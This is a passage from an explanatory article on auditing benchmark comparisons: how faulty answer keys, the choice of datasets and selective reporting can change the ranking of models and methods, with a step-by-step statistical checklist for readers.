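Suppose again that a model scores 80%. Reviewers check 50 of its passes and find five wrong, so they uphold 90%. They also check 50 of its failures and find that 20 were good solutions, so they overturn 40%. The corrected score is 72% plus 8%, which is still 80%. If the reviewers had checked only the failures, they would have raised the score to 88%. With samples of this size, the corrected score has a standard error of between 3 and 4 points. Most of that error comes from the passes, because each pass in the sample represents eight passes, so it makes sense to review more passes than failures.

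When comparing two models, reviewers need to treat both models' results in the same way. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems, and each fails 40 because of bad tests, with 20 of those problems in common. An evaluator who checks only the new model's failures will delete its 40. The new model then scores 87.0%, while the baseline, which had passed 20 of the deleted problems, scores 82.6%. This gap appears even though the models were tied before the audit and every deleted problem was faulty.

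### Finding suspect questions from patterns of answers

Reading thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to decide which to read first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses patterns in models' answers to pick out questions for experts to review. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, do this with a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In the version they use, the chance that a model's answer matches the answer key is

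*c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and an extremely strong one with probability *d*.

For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models are more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fit the curve to each question with *d* fixed at 1 and again with *d* fixed at 0. They flag the question if the curve with *d* = 0 fits better, which suggests that stronger models are less likely to match the key.

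They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some test science or mathematics, and others test whether a model can choose the best of several replies. The method flagged 874 questions. Among the 200 most suspect, 95% had a wrong answer key, excluding questions with no clear best answer. Across all 874, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

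These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong. People who reviewed the most suspect questions found that it sometimes accepted the key when they would have said no answer was clearly best. The method also needs many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspect questions had a wrong key, compared with 71% when only seven were used.

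Deleting the flagged questions automatically would be a mistake because, by definition, strong models tend to get them wrong. Removing them would raise those models' scores whether or not the answer keys were faulty. Land and Bikel point out that a sound question can produce the same pattern if weak models guess at random while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer. They treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses a different screening method, treats its own flagged questions the same way.

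Reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged questions. There are so many of these that a 3% fault rate means several hundred are faulty. The method also cannot catch a wrong answer key that every model agrees with, because it sets aside questions that all the generative models answered the same way.

The flagged questions can also help identify models that match faulty keys too often. One highly ranked model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the keys the method identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to these benchmarks. They could not test either explanation because the training data are not public.

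## How often the choice of datasets decides the winner

Several teams have measured how easily the choice of which datasets to include can change which method comes first. They usually take a comparison in which every method has a score on every dataset, then recalculate the ranking on parts of it. This shows how much a selection could change the result, but not whether researchers made such a selection in any particular paper, let alone dropped a baseline's best tasks. Evidence on actual practice comes mostly from studies of how new methods perform when other people test them.

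### How many methods could be called best

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compares seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks that predict the next values in a series, such as monthly tourist numbers. The paper reports using 13 datasets, though its list has 14 entries. It ranks the 13 methods by forecasting error on subsets of the datasets of different sizes, and counts how many methods come first on at least one subset.

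Forecasting papers typically use three to six datasets. By choosing which four to report, a researcher could present six of the 13 methods (46%) as the best and ten (77%) as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures rise to seven (54%) and 12 (92%). Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, which suggests that about four methods could still come first with six. Ten could still reach the top three.

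"Risk" here means the share of methods that come first on at least one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets from the 13. The 46% is therefore not the chance that an ordinary four-dataset comparison names the wrong winner. In the invented ten-task table, for example, the new model leads overall, but the baseline leads on 37 of the 120 possible sets of seven tasks. The risk is 100% because each model leads on at least one set, even though a random choice of seven tasks would put the baseline ahead only 31% of the time.

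Requiring researchers to report six datasets would probably protect less against selective choice if the candidate pool were larger. Six is nearly half of 13, which limits how much a researcher can hide, but someone picking six from a pool of 100 has far more freedom.

Selecting datasets could improve the rankings of some methods much more than others. The ranks of two neural networks, TCN and Informer, ran from first to last depending on the dataset. By choosing which datasets to include, a researcher could make Informer look like the best method on up to five datasets and TCN on up to six. DeepAR, another neural network, also had a wide range of ranks, though it did worst overall. The ranks of ETS, a classical method based on exponential smoothing, varied less, apart from one dataset on which it came 12th. This fits the formula for dropping tasks according to the baseline's advantage on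 them, in which the added lead grows with the spread of the differences between two models.

The neural network NHITS tied with ETS for the best median rank, and a researcher could also present it as the top method by choosing anywhere from one to six datasets. Its results on the chosen datasets looked much like those of Informer and TCN, so a reader who saw only those results couldn't have told that NHITS was strong overall and the other two were erratic.

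In a similar analysis, Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 sets, a much smaller share of the field than in forecasting. Many of the models were variations on the same design, so some of the leads may have been tiny. The top three varied more, with nearly 60 different orderings, but a swap between second and third place is enough to count as a new ordering.

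Dehghani and colleagues examined how dropping a single task changes the rankings in Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process very long inputs. The suite's makers had ranked 11 models. Without ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists, the overall winner fell to third, and a model from outside the original top three took first place. Without a path-tracing task, the original runner-up came first. But the winner stayed the same when they left out either of the two text tasks, so the effect depends on which task is dropped.

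They also tested 32 image models on the 19 tasks of VTAB, a suite divided into three groups. Each group had a different winner. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the ranking on the full suite, so on average the two rankings put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order. Changing the tasks can therefore change the winner while leaving most of the ranking intact.

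A small selection of datasets can give nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, searched for such selections. For time series classification, their best strategy chose five datasets out of 112, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the full one, though the top two methods could still swap places at that correlation. In recommender systems, where they had 30 datasets, careful selection was hardly better than random choice.

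### Defensible choices that change the ranking

Besides choosing datasets, researchers choose a metric and decide how to combine scores and what to do when a method fails to produce a result. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, varied all of these together. They started from a published comparison that used 18 datasets to test 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive.

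| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Datasets | 9: all 18, or about half of them, split by a feature such as the number of patients |
| Metric | 2: one measures the accuracy of predicted survival probabilities, the other only whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk |
| Missing results | 4 ways to fill them in |
| Combining scores | 4, including the mean, the median and the average rank |

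These options give 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one, and four more came second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, ignores all information about individual patients, yet it reached third place. Ten methods also came last or joint last in at least one combination.

Some methods still did well more often than others. One that used only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations, while others reached the top only under very specific conditions.

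Because few honest researchers would try 288 designs and publish the best one, Nießl and colleagues also imitated someone who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option suits a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more finished one place below it. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes from the original design.

The choice of metric and the choice of datasets affected the ranking most. How the team treated missing results and combined scores usually mattered less. The effects of these choices also depended on one another, and datasets mattered much less under the metric that depends only on the order of patients. When the team drew random groups of datasets and kept the other choices fixed, the rankings varied most for small groups.

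All the dataset options in the main analysis depend on features that anyone could check in advance. A researcher could defend testing only on datasets with many patients, because the results are more reliable, or only on those with few, because small studies are common. Such a rule doesn't depend on any scores, but it offers little protection if the researcher chooses it after seeing how each option changes the ranking.

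The ranking of methods in this comparison was probably easier to change than most, because many of the differences between methods were small and each method's performance varied widely across datasets. Nießl and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other benchmarks, and note that statistical tests might have given steadier conclusions than ranks did.

### New methods in other people's comparisons

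New methods usually first appear in papers by their developers. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, checked whether the advantage reported in such papers lasts. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They searched 27 studies for pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later comparison by people who had developed neither.

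The table shows how often the newer method did better. Ties count as half a win.

| What the team counted | Papers introducing the newer method | Later neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Because the same pairs appear in both columns, real progress can't explain the gap between the columns. The newer methods do seem somewhat better, since they still won more than half of the neutral comparisons. But their developers' papers made the improvement look much more consistent than it was.

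"Neutral" here means only that a paper's authors had no reason to favour either of the two older methods. In a neutral comparison study, the authors have no stake in any of the methods, whereas some of the later papers introduced a third method, which gave their authors a stake in the overall result.

Dataset choice is only one of several possible causes of the gap. As Buchka and colleagues point out, developers know their own method best and are more likely to look for a bug when it does badly. They may also try several versions and report the one that did best. Selective publication could add to the gap even if every developer chose datasets at random. If journals mostly accept methods that win, some of the published wins will be lucky, and later tests will show weaker results, which is another regression effect.

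The study has its own weaknesses. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the methods, and some of the graphs were hard to read. The team did not search the literature systematically, and it could not calculate a margin of error because the comparisons overlapped too much.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later examined which part of a study's design most affects its results. They used two pairs of rival methods, one pair for sorting cancer patients into subtypes and the other for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups. They repeated each method's original tests, then ran the method on the tests that its rival's developers had used. All four methods did well on their own developers' tests, but three did worse on their rival's. Changing the datasets had the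 largest effect in both pairs.

In its developers' tests, PINSPlus, one of the two subtyping methods, found groups of patients with significantly different survival in 25 of 34 cancer datasets, far more than its three competitors did. But on the ten datasets used to test its rival, NEMO, PINSPlus was among the three worst methods on the same kind of measure.

Yet those ten cancer types were also among the original 34, and PINSPlus had found significant differences in nine of them. The two teams had processed the data differently, so they ended up with different patients and measurements. What a team keeps within each dataset can therefore matter as much as which datasets it chooses, and a list of dataset names doesn't show this.

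The pattern was similar for the gene methods, which were tested on simulated data. SFMEB came first in 13 of the 15 settings its developers had designed, but last in 17 of the 24 designed by the rival's developers. It was clearly the best in five of the remaining seven, where most of the genes with different activity were more active in the same group. SFMEB's developers had mainly simulated data of that kind.

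NEMO was the exception and stayed ahead of its competitors on PINSPlus's tests. Its developers had evaluated it with a design they had already used for a general comparison of older methods, so they had little opportunity to shape the tests around NEMO. We would expect this result if fixing the design in advance helps, but it is only one case.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues don't assume that any of the four teams chose tests to favour its own method, though they can't rule it out. Developers tend to build a method for the kind of data they know and then test it on that data. They may also keep adjusting the method until it works well on the datasets they later report. Either habit can give a new method an advantage even if nobody drops a dataset. Four methods are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The researchers stopped at four because most papers lacked working code that reproduced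 their results, so the developers of these four methods were more open than most.

In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) looked for signs of dataset selection in 28 papers, published between 1994 and 2025, on methods for choosing which input variables a model should use. They calculated each paper's win rate, the percentage of datasets on which the new method beat every baseline. The average was 78% across the 25 papers for which they give a figure.

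Win rates were lower in papers with more datasets. They averaged 87% in papers with up to four datasets and 70% in those with five or more, based on the figures in the study's table. If researchers chose datasets at random, the average win rate should be about the same whether they used three or 15. The drop could therefore mean that short lists of datasets tend to favour the new method.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that papers with more datasets also tended to have more baselines. A new method that is no better than the others will beat a single baseline half the time, but it will beat seven at once only one time in eight. Papers from the 2020s had 7.7 baselines on average, compared with 2.6 before 2010. Beating the existing methods may also have become harder as the field matured.

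Together, the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods accounted for a third of the variation in win rates. Ebiele and colleagues chose the papers by hand. When a paper reported several sets of results, they used the one with the highest win rate, so the 78% is probably too high. They suggest that a clear win across many datasets and baselines should raise the question of selection bias. That seems too suspicious without other evidence, since a much better method would produce the same result.

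### Looking for selective reporting by AI developers

Researchers can rarely repeat the DNA study's before-and-after comparison for commercial AI models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examines 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and finds that 98.2% have results from only one party. Only 180 have results from both the model's developer and an outside evaluator.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability on a single scale. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or publish only flattering scores, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. The study finds no statistically significant sign of either practice.

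The team classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight AI developers had ever published a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks created since 2024. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. Capability estimates from two separate sets of benchmarks aren't directly comparable, so the team put one benchmark in both sets to link them, then repeated the analysis with different linking benchmarks.

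On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported set, equivalent to two or three months of AI progress. To see whether chance could explain this, the team randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each link, and measured the gap each time. The p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one, averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, all above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

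With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The paper doesn't calculate the test's power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the true gap would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five. If the true gap were 0.12 units, the test would miss it about four times out of five. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect across the industry, but weak evidence against a modest one.

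The ten strongest models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so even a modest advantage of 0.12 for one developer could change their order.

The test also wasn't designed to detect the omission of a rival's best tasks. It counts a benchmark as reported for every developer once any of them has published a score on it. If one company leaves out a benchmark on which its rival is strong, and the rival publishes its own score, the test misses the omission. The gap is also an average over many models, so if each company favoured tests that suited its own models, the effects could partly cancel out.

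The same study gives some evidence that leading models differ enough for the choice of datasets to matter. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, though Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. The team calls this weak evidence of specialisation. A suite would probably favour Claude models if it had more coding tasks and Gemini models if it had more image tasks.

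The choice of benchmarks had much less effect on the study's estimate of how fast AI is improving than on its ranking of the top ten models. With all the benchmarks, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year. When the team dropped some benchmarks at random and repeated the calculation 100 times, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the runs, so the improvement still looked rapid.

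## Checking a published comparison, step by step

A reader with only a paper and some public scores can often work out how much the paper's result depends on the choice of tasks. For example, suppose a paper reports that the new model in the earlier ten-task table beats the baseline by 4.1 points on tasks 4 to 10, and doesn't mention tasks 1, 2 and 3.

| Step | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the candidate pool | The paper, its appendices and code, and the suites it cites |
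| 2. Compare the baseline's scores on dropped and kept tasks | The baseline's score on every task in the pool |
| 3. Find the break-even point | The same, plus the new model's reported scores |
| 4. Vary the cut-off | Both models' scores on every task |
| 5. Compare the reported set with other sets | Both models' scores on every task |
| 6. Rerun the baseline | Access to the baseline, and new questions |
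| 7. Change the reference model | Both models' scores, and a third model's |
| 8. Test on later tasks | Access to both models |

Steps 4, 5 and 7 require the new model's scores on the missing tasks. If nobody has published them, the reader has to run the model.

Medical researchers have worked for longer on a similar problem, called outcome reporting bias. A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, and the researchers may choose which ones to publish after seeing the results. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) states that statistically significant outcomes have 2.2 to 4.7 times higher odds of being fully reported than other outcomes. Several of the steps below have a medical counterpart.

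### Step 1: Rebuild the candidate pool

Papers rarely list every task their authors considered, so a reader has to piece the list together from the suites a paper cites, the team's earlier papers, earlier versions of the same paper, the appendices and the evaluation code. The T0 paper's LAMBADA scores, for example, are in an appendix.

Medical reviewers organise this search with an outcome matrix, which has a row for each trial and a column for each outcome. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2010) explain how to build one in *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*. The matrix helps reviewers identify unpublished results that must exist. Kirkham and colleagues give an example from a review of an epilepsy drug. All 11 trials reported how many patients had at least 50% fewer seizures, but only six fully reported how many had none. The researchers in the other five trials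 could have worked out the second figure from the seizure counts they used for the first.

For benchmarks, the table can have a row for each paper and a column for each task. If a paper reports an average for a whole suite but gives individual scores for only some of the tasks, the team must have scores for the others.

The medical reviewers then grade each gap by how suspicious it is. Their grades fall into four groups, which could be adapted to benchmarks like this:

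| Evidence about the missing task | Example | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The team ran it and analysed the result | The text discusses the task, but no table gives a score | Usually high |
| The team ran it, but may not have analysed it | The published code includes the task | A matter of judgement |
| It is unclear whether the team ran it | The paper reports every other task in the same suite | A matter of judgement |
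| The team did not run it | The paper says that the team couldn't get a licence | None |

These judgements can easily be wrong. Dwan and colleagues graded the missing results in a review of magnesium for asthma, then asked the trials' authors what had happened. Eight trials had not reported hospital admissions, and the grade was correct for only one. In three of the others, every patient was in hospital throughout the study, so there was nothing to report. For lung function, three of the four grades were correct.

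Dwan and colleagues therefore advise contacting the authors before grading anything. They got replies about nine of the ten trials, even though some of the trials were many years old. They also recommend that at least two people grade each gap independently.

Benchmark teams can have equally ordinary reasons for leaving tasks out. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) describe a large collection of datasets that many papers use only in part. They praise one team that tested on 17 small datasets and explained that its algorithm was slow. They say that when a paper gives no reason, an outsider has essentially no way to tell whether the authors chose the datasets before or after seeing results. For several years the archive's managers gave access only to researchers who informally pledged to test on every dataset, but some still reported results on only a few.

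### Step 2: Compare the baseline's scores on dropped and kept tasks

In the example, the baseline averages 85 on the three missing tasks and 55 on the seven reported ones. To see whether chance could explain this 30-point gap, a reader can list all 120 ways of dropping three tasks from ten and compute the gap for each. Only one produces a gap this large. If the omissions had nothing to do with the baseline's scores, the probability of such a gap would be 1 in 120, or *p* = 0.008.

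This is a permutation test, an idea that Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. With a larger pool, nobody can list every possibility. There are more than two trillion ways to drop 15 tasks from 50, for instance. The reader can instead have a computer draw *m* random selections and count the number, *b*, that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then

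*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real selection as one of the possible selections. Phipson and Smyth found that genetics researchers often left out this step, which made their p-values too small and sometimes exactly zero.

The test assumes that any three tasks were equally likely to be left out. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, call this kind of test a "quasi-randomization test" because nobody actually made the selection at random. They show why the difference matters with a hospital trial in Melbourne that withdrew weekend services from six wards, one ward a month, in random order. There are 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. On the simplest measure of patients' length of stay, shuffling the order of the wards gave *p* = 0.083. Shuffling the patients' admission months or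 wards gave p-values close to zero, but patients in different wards are not interchangeable, because the wards have different specialities.

Benchmark teams often drop tasks in groups, as T0's developers did with question answering. Suppose the ten tasks fall into four types, and tasks 1 to 3 are the only reading tasks. A team that left out one whole type had only four options, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. A reader who shuffled tasks individually would get 0.008 and overstate the evidence.

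The result also depends on which tasks the reader includes in the pool. If the paper had also left out two tasks on which the baseline scored 35 and 30, the baseline would average 64 on the five missing tasks, and about a quarter of all possible selections would give a gap at least as large.

With few tasks, the test misses most selective omissions. If a team drops one task out of ten, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. If it drops three, only four of the 120 possible choices give a p-value below 0.05. Dropping tasks 1, 3 and 5 would add 1.6 points to the new model's lead but give a p-value of 0.058.

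In the T0 comparison, for example, GPT-3 averaged 59.7 on the nine included datasets in the earlier table and 58.8 on the 14 omitted ones, which gives a p-value of about a half. But a result like this doesn't rule out selection on a single dataset, such as LAMBADA.

A low p-value can also have an innocent explanation. A headroom rule removes the baseline's best tasks by design, so if the paper states such a rule, the test adds no new information. Leaving out older tasks is another common cause. A team may consider them outdated, and the baseline may do well on them because developers have had years to improve performance on them.

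### Step 3: Find the break-even point

The next step is to calculate how badly the new model would have to do on the missing tasks to lose its lead. The baseline scored 640 points over the ten tasks. The new model scored 414 on the seven reported ones, so it needs another 226 to tie, an average of 75.3 on the three missing tasks. This assumption is less extreme than the bounds used earlier for SWE-bench scores, which allowed for a model failing or passing every missing problem.

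The reader then has to judge whether 75.3 is likely. It is 16 points above the new model's average on the reported tasks, but the missing tasks are much easier for the baseline. A straight line fitted to the seven reported tasks predicts that the new model would average 84.4 on the missing ones, which would leave it 2.7 points ahead overall. The new model actually averaged 78.0 on them and led by 0.8 overall. The prediction was too high because it extrapolated from tasks on which the baseline scored between 40 and 70 to tasks on which it scored between 80 and 90.

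A result becomes doubtful when the break-even score is near or above what the new model could plausibly achieve. This doesn't show why the tasks are missing, because a lead can be just as fragile if a software fault removed them. With only three missing tasks, one unexpected score can also change the answer. If the new model had scored 70 on task 3 instead of 78, the two models would have tied.

Medical reviewers do a similar calculation. In the magnesium review, the treatment appeared to cut children's hospital admissions by 31%. When Dwan and colleagues allowed for a suspicious gap in one trial's results, the estimate fell to 24% but stayed statistically significant. One more missing trial could have made it non-significant.

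They used a formula for the largest bias that missing results are likely to cause, which Williamson and Gamble (2007), in *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, adapted from work by the statisticians John Copas and Dan Jackson. When all trials are equally precise, the formula becomes

largest bias = σ × *L*

Here σ is the standard error of each trial's result, and *L* is the same as in the formula for dropping a baseline's best tasks and depends only on the share of results that are missing. In a cancer review where five trials gave results and four didn't, the adjustment removed almost nine tenths of the estimated effect.

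The formula can underestimate the bias when it is applied only to the reported tasks. The new model's leads on the seven reported tasks have a spread of 2.2 points. With three tenths of the tasks missing, *L* is 0.50, so the largest bias would be about 1.1 points. The true bias is 3.3 points. Dropping the worst results also removed most of the spread, which is 6.0 points over all ten tasks. Williamson and Gamble found in simulations that the formula can substantially underestimate the bias when there are only a few small trials. They recommend using it to test how robust a conclusion is, because they think nobody can truly correct for the bias without knowing exactly how the results were selected.

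### Step 4: Vary the cut-off

If the new model's scores on the missing tasks are available, a reader can vary the cut-off for excluding tasks and see how the model's lead over the baseline changes. For comparison, the table also shows the lead when the baseline's worst tasks are dropped instead.

| Tasks dropped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's lead without the baseline's best tasks | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
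| New model's lead without the baseline's worst tasks | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −3.2 |

Both the size of the lead and its statistical significance depend on the cut-off. By an ordinary t-test, the lead is not significant across all ten tasks or when task 1 is dropped, but it becomes significant when task 2 is also dropped.

A cut-off is more suspicious if it isn't a round number, or if a slightly different one would change the conclusion. In this comparison, dropping every task on which the baseline scored 80 or more would raise neither concern, because 80 is a round number and any cut-off above 70 and up to 80 would leave the same seven tasks.

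As the earlier formula implies, the lead will usually rise whenever the two models have different strengths, so a steady rise doesn't show that anyone chose the cut-off for its effect. The six leads in the first row also aren't independent evidence, because each set of tasks contains the next, and with ten tasks one unusual result can affect the whole row.

The same approach works for other decisions, such as which metric to use or how to average the scores. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, a term that Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016. The researcher repeats the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. The study of cancer survival methods that tried 288 combinations is an example.

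The 288 rankings are hard to read in a table, so *Multiplicity of design and analysis options in benchmark studies* (2023), by Sauer, Herrmann and colleagues, presents them as a map. (Christina Sauer published the original study under the name Nießl.) Each point is a method or a combination of choices, and each method lies closest to the combinations that rank it highest. Lines join combinations that differ in only one choice, so the longest lines show which choices change the ranking most.

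### Step 5: Compare the reported set with other sets

The cut-offs in step 4 all follow the order of the baseline's scores. A broader check is to calculate the new model's lead on every set of seven tasks. Of the 120 sets, the reported one gives the largest lead, and only 17 give a lead of more than two points.

The chance of picking the most favourable set at random is again 1 in 120, but this doesn't double the evidence from step 2, because both steps detect the same omission. The baseline's three best tasks are also the three on which it beats the new model. A reader who checks many papers can also expect some false alarms. If 120 papers each dropped three of ten tasks at random, about one would drop the three whose omission most favours its new model.

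Dau and colleagues showed how misleading an extreme set can be. They invented a deliberately bad method that throws away the first quarter of each time series and compares the rest in the standard way. They then wrote a mock report, using only correct numbers, in which it beat the standard method on all 20 datasets listed. On the full archive of 85 datasets, the method improved accuracy by at least one percentage point on only 19, because one of the 20 reported wins was smaller than that. On one dataset left out of the report, its accuracy was 23 points worse.

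Developers can also arrive at an extreme set without comparing sets, if they test a method mainly on the kind of data they built it for, as with the gene method SFMEB.

If the new model's scores on the missing tasks aren't available, a reader can compare the reported lead with what pure selection could achieve. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, work this out for a method that is no better than the baseline, assuming its leads on different datasets follow a bell curve. If its developer can choose one dataset to report from a pool of *N*, the chance of finding a "significant" win at the usual 5% level is

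1 − 0.95^*N*

This is 40% for a pool of ten and 97% for a pool of 66.

Longer lists of datasets helped in Roque and colleagues' pool of 13. But Komiyama and Maehara prove that if a developer can leave out more than half of the pool, a longer list makes a false claim easier to make, because the average lead on the chosen datasets stays about the same while the margin of error shrinks.

They also propose a "conservative" p-value, which assumes that the developer reported only the best results. A reader needs to know the size of the pool to calculate it. Reporting only the best ten of 30 results can give a worthless method an average lead of about 1.1 times the spread of the leads, so an honest team whose method is truly better by less than that would usually fail the test.

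Tests for reporting bias in medical research can also have low power. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* compares the number of statistically significant trials on a topic with the expected number. In simulations, a positive result made reporting bias moderately or much more likely, but a negative result was not very informative. Williamson and Gamble note that tests for lopsided results have low power with the five to ten trials in a typical review. A suite of ten tasks is no bigger, so passing step 2 or step 5 doesn't prove that the selection was fair.

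### Step 6: Rerun the baseline

A reader with access to the baseline can check for the regression effect by retesting the baseline on new questions like those in the reported tasks. If its average rises, part of the new model's lead may have been luck.

The baseline's score can also rise because the reader used a better prompt or the developer updated the model. Rerunning the dropped tasks helps to distinguish these causes from the regression effect. A better prompt should raise the baseline's scores on both the kept and the dropped tasks, whereas the regression effect should raise them on the kept tasks and lower them on the dropped ones.

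When a team has left out whole tasks, this check is usually too weak to be conclusive. If each of the ten tasks has 100 questions, the regression effect would raise the baseline's average on the seven kept tasks by only about 0.6 points, while the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Having more questions per task reduces the noise, but it reduces the regression effect faster. The check is more useful when a team has filtered individual questions.

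A rerun that changes nothing doesn't clear the comparison either, because it leaves the composition effect in place.

### Step 7: Change the reference model

The reader next applies the paper's selection rule using another model's scores. Suppose a third model does best on tasks 2, 5 and 7, and dropping those three leaves the new model 1.3 points ahead of the baseline. If using most other models' scores also gave a lead of about that size, the reported 4.1-point lead would depend on using the baseline's scores to choose which tasks to drop.

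The new model's three best tasks are also tasks 1, 2 and 3, so dropping its top three would leave the same seven tasks and the same lead. This supports an innocent explanation, that these tasks are the easiest in the pool. But the result depends on the exact rule. If the team drops every task with a score of 80 or more, using the baseline's scores removes three tasks, while using the new model's scores removes only one and leaves a lead of 2.0 points.

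Even when the lead depends on the baseline, the team may have had no better choice of reference model, as was arguably true of SuperGLUE and BERT. This step is also unlikely to detect this dependence when the same tasks are easy for different models, since different reference models will then remove nearly the same tasks. Phang and colleagues could see clear differences because they had 18 reference models and filtered thousands of individual questions.

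### Step 8: Test on tasks published later

Tasks published after the paper can't have been dropped from its comparison, so testing both models on them helps check for selection. If the new model's lead over the baseline holds up, selection probably doesn't explain much of it. If the lead disappears, selection is one possible reason, but the later tasks may also be harder or cover different skills, or the new model may have been trained on some of the older tasks.

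Komiyama and Maehara give a formal version of this check, in which an "inspector" tests both methods on newly drawn datasets and compares the average lead with the reported one:

*Z* = (reported lead − new lead) / (*s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*k*))

Here *s* is the spread of the leads across datasets, *n* is the number of datasets in the paper, and *k* is the number the inspector drew. A value above about 1.6 suggests that the reported datasets were unusually favourable.

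They tried it on two standard methods for sorting data into two classes, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. The trees did better on average over 66 datasets. By reporting only the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression, they could make it look significantly better than the trees (*p* = 0.003). They then ran 1,000 trials, each time drawing five of the 66 datasets at random, and the check detected the bias in 959 of them.

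This success rate depends on how extreme the selection was. In the ten-task example, suppose the reader finds seven later tasks and the new model leads by 0.8 points on them, as it did over the full pool. The p-value for the gap between 4.1 and 0.8 is about 0.15, which is weak evidence. Even with an unlimited number of later tasks, it would be about 0.07, because the paper reported only seven. To detect a gap of this size four times out of five, the reader would need roughly 40 tasks in the paper and 40 later ones.

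### Why per-task results matter

Most of these steps are impossible if a paper gives only an average or a count of wins. An average of 59.1 against 55.0 doesn't show which tasks went into it, so a reader can't check it against public scores for the baseline. Sauer (2025) adds in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* that averages make sense only for metrics comparable across datasets, and that a few extreme results can distort them.

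Counting wins avoids those two problems but ignores how large each win is. In the ten-task table, the new model wins at least four tasks in every possible set of seven, including the 37 sets on which the baseline has the higher average because its few wins are large.

A win count can also make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If the two models were equally good, the new model would have a 1 in 128 chance (0.008) of winning all seven reported tasks. Over the full pool it wins seven out of ten, and under the same assumption the probability of winning at least seven is 0.17.

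Per-task scores can suggest a problem even when a reader doesn't know which tasks were left out. The new model's lead averages 2.0 points on the three reported tasks where the baseline scores 60 or more, and 5.8 points on the other four. This gives the reader a reason to ask how the two models compare on tasks where the baseline scores even higher.

But per-task scores are not enough unless the reader also knows which pool the reported tasks were chosen from. The mock report by Dau and colleagues listed the error rate for each of its 20 datasets, and nothing in that table looks wrong until the reader learns that 65 others were left out.

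### How to word a finding

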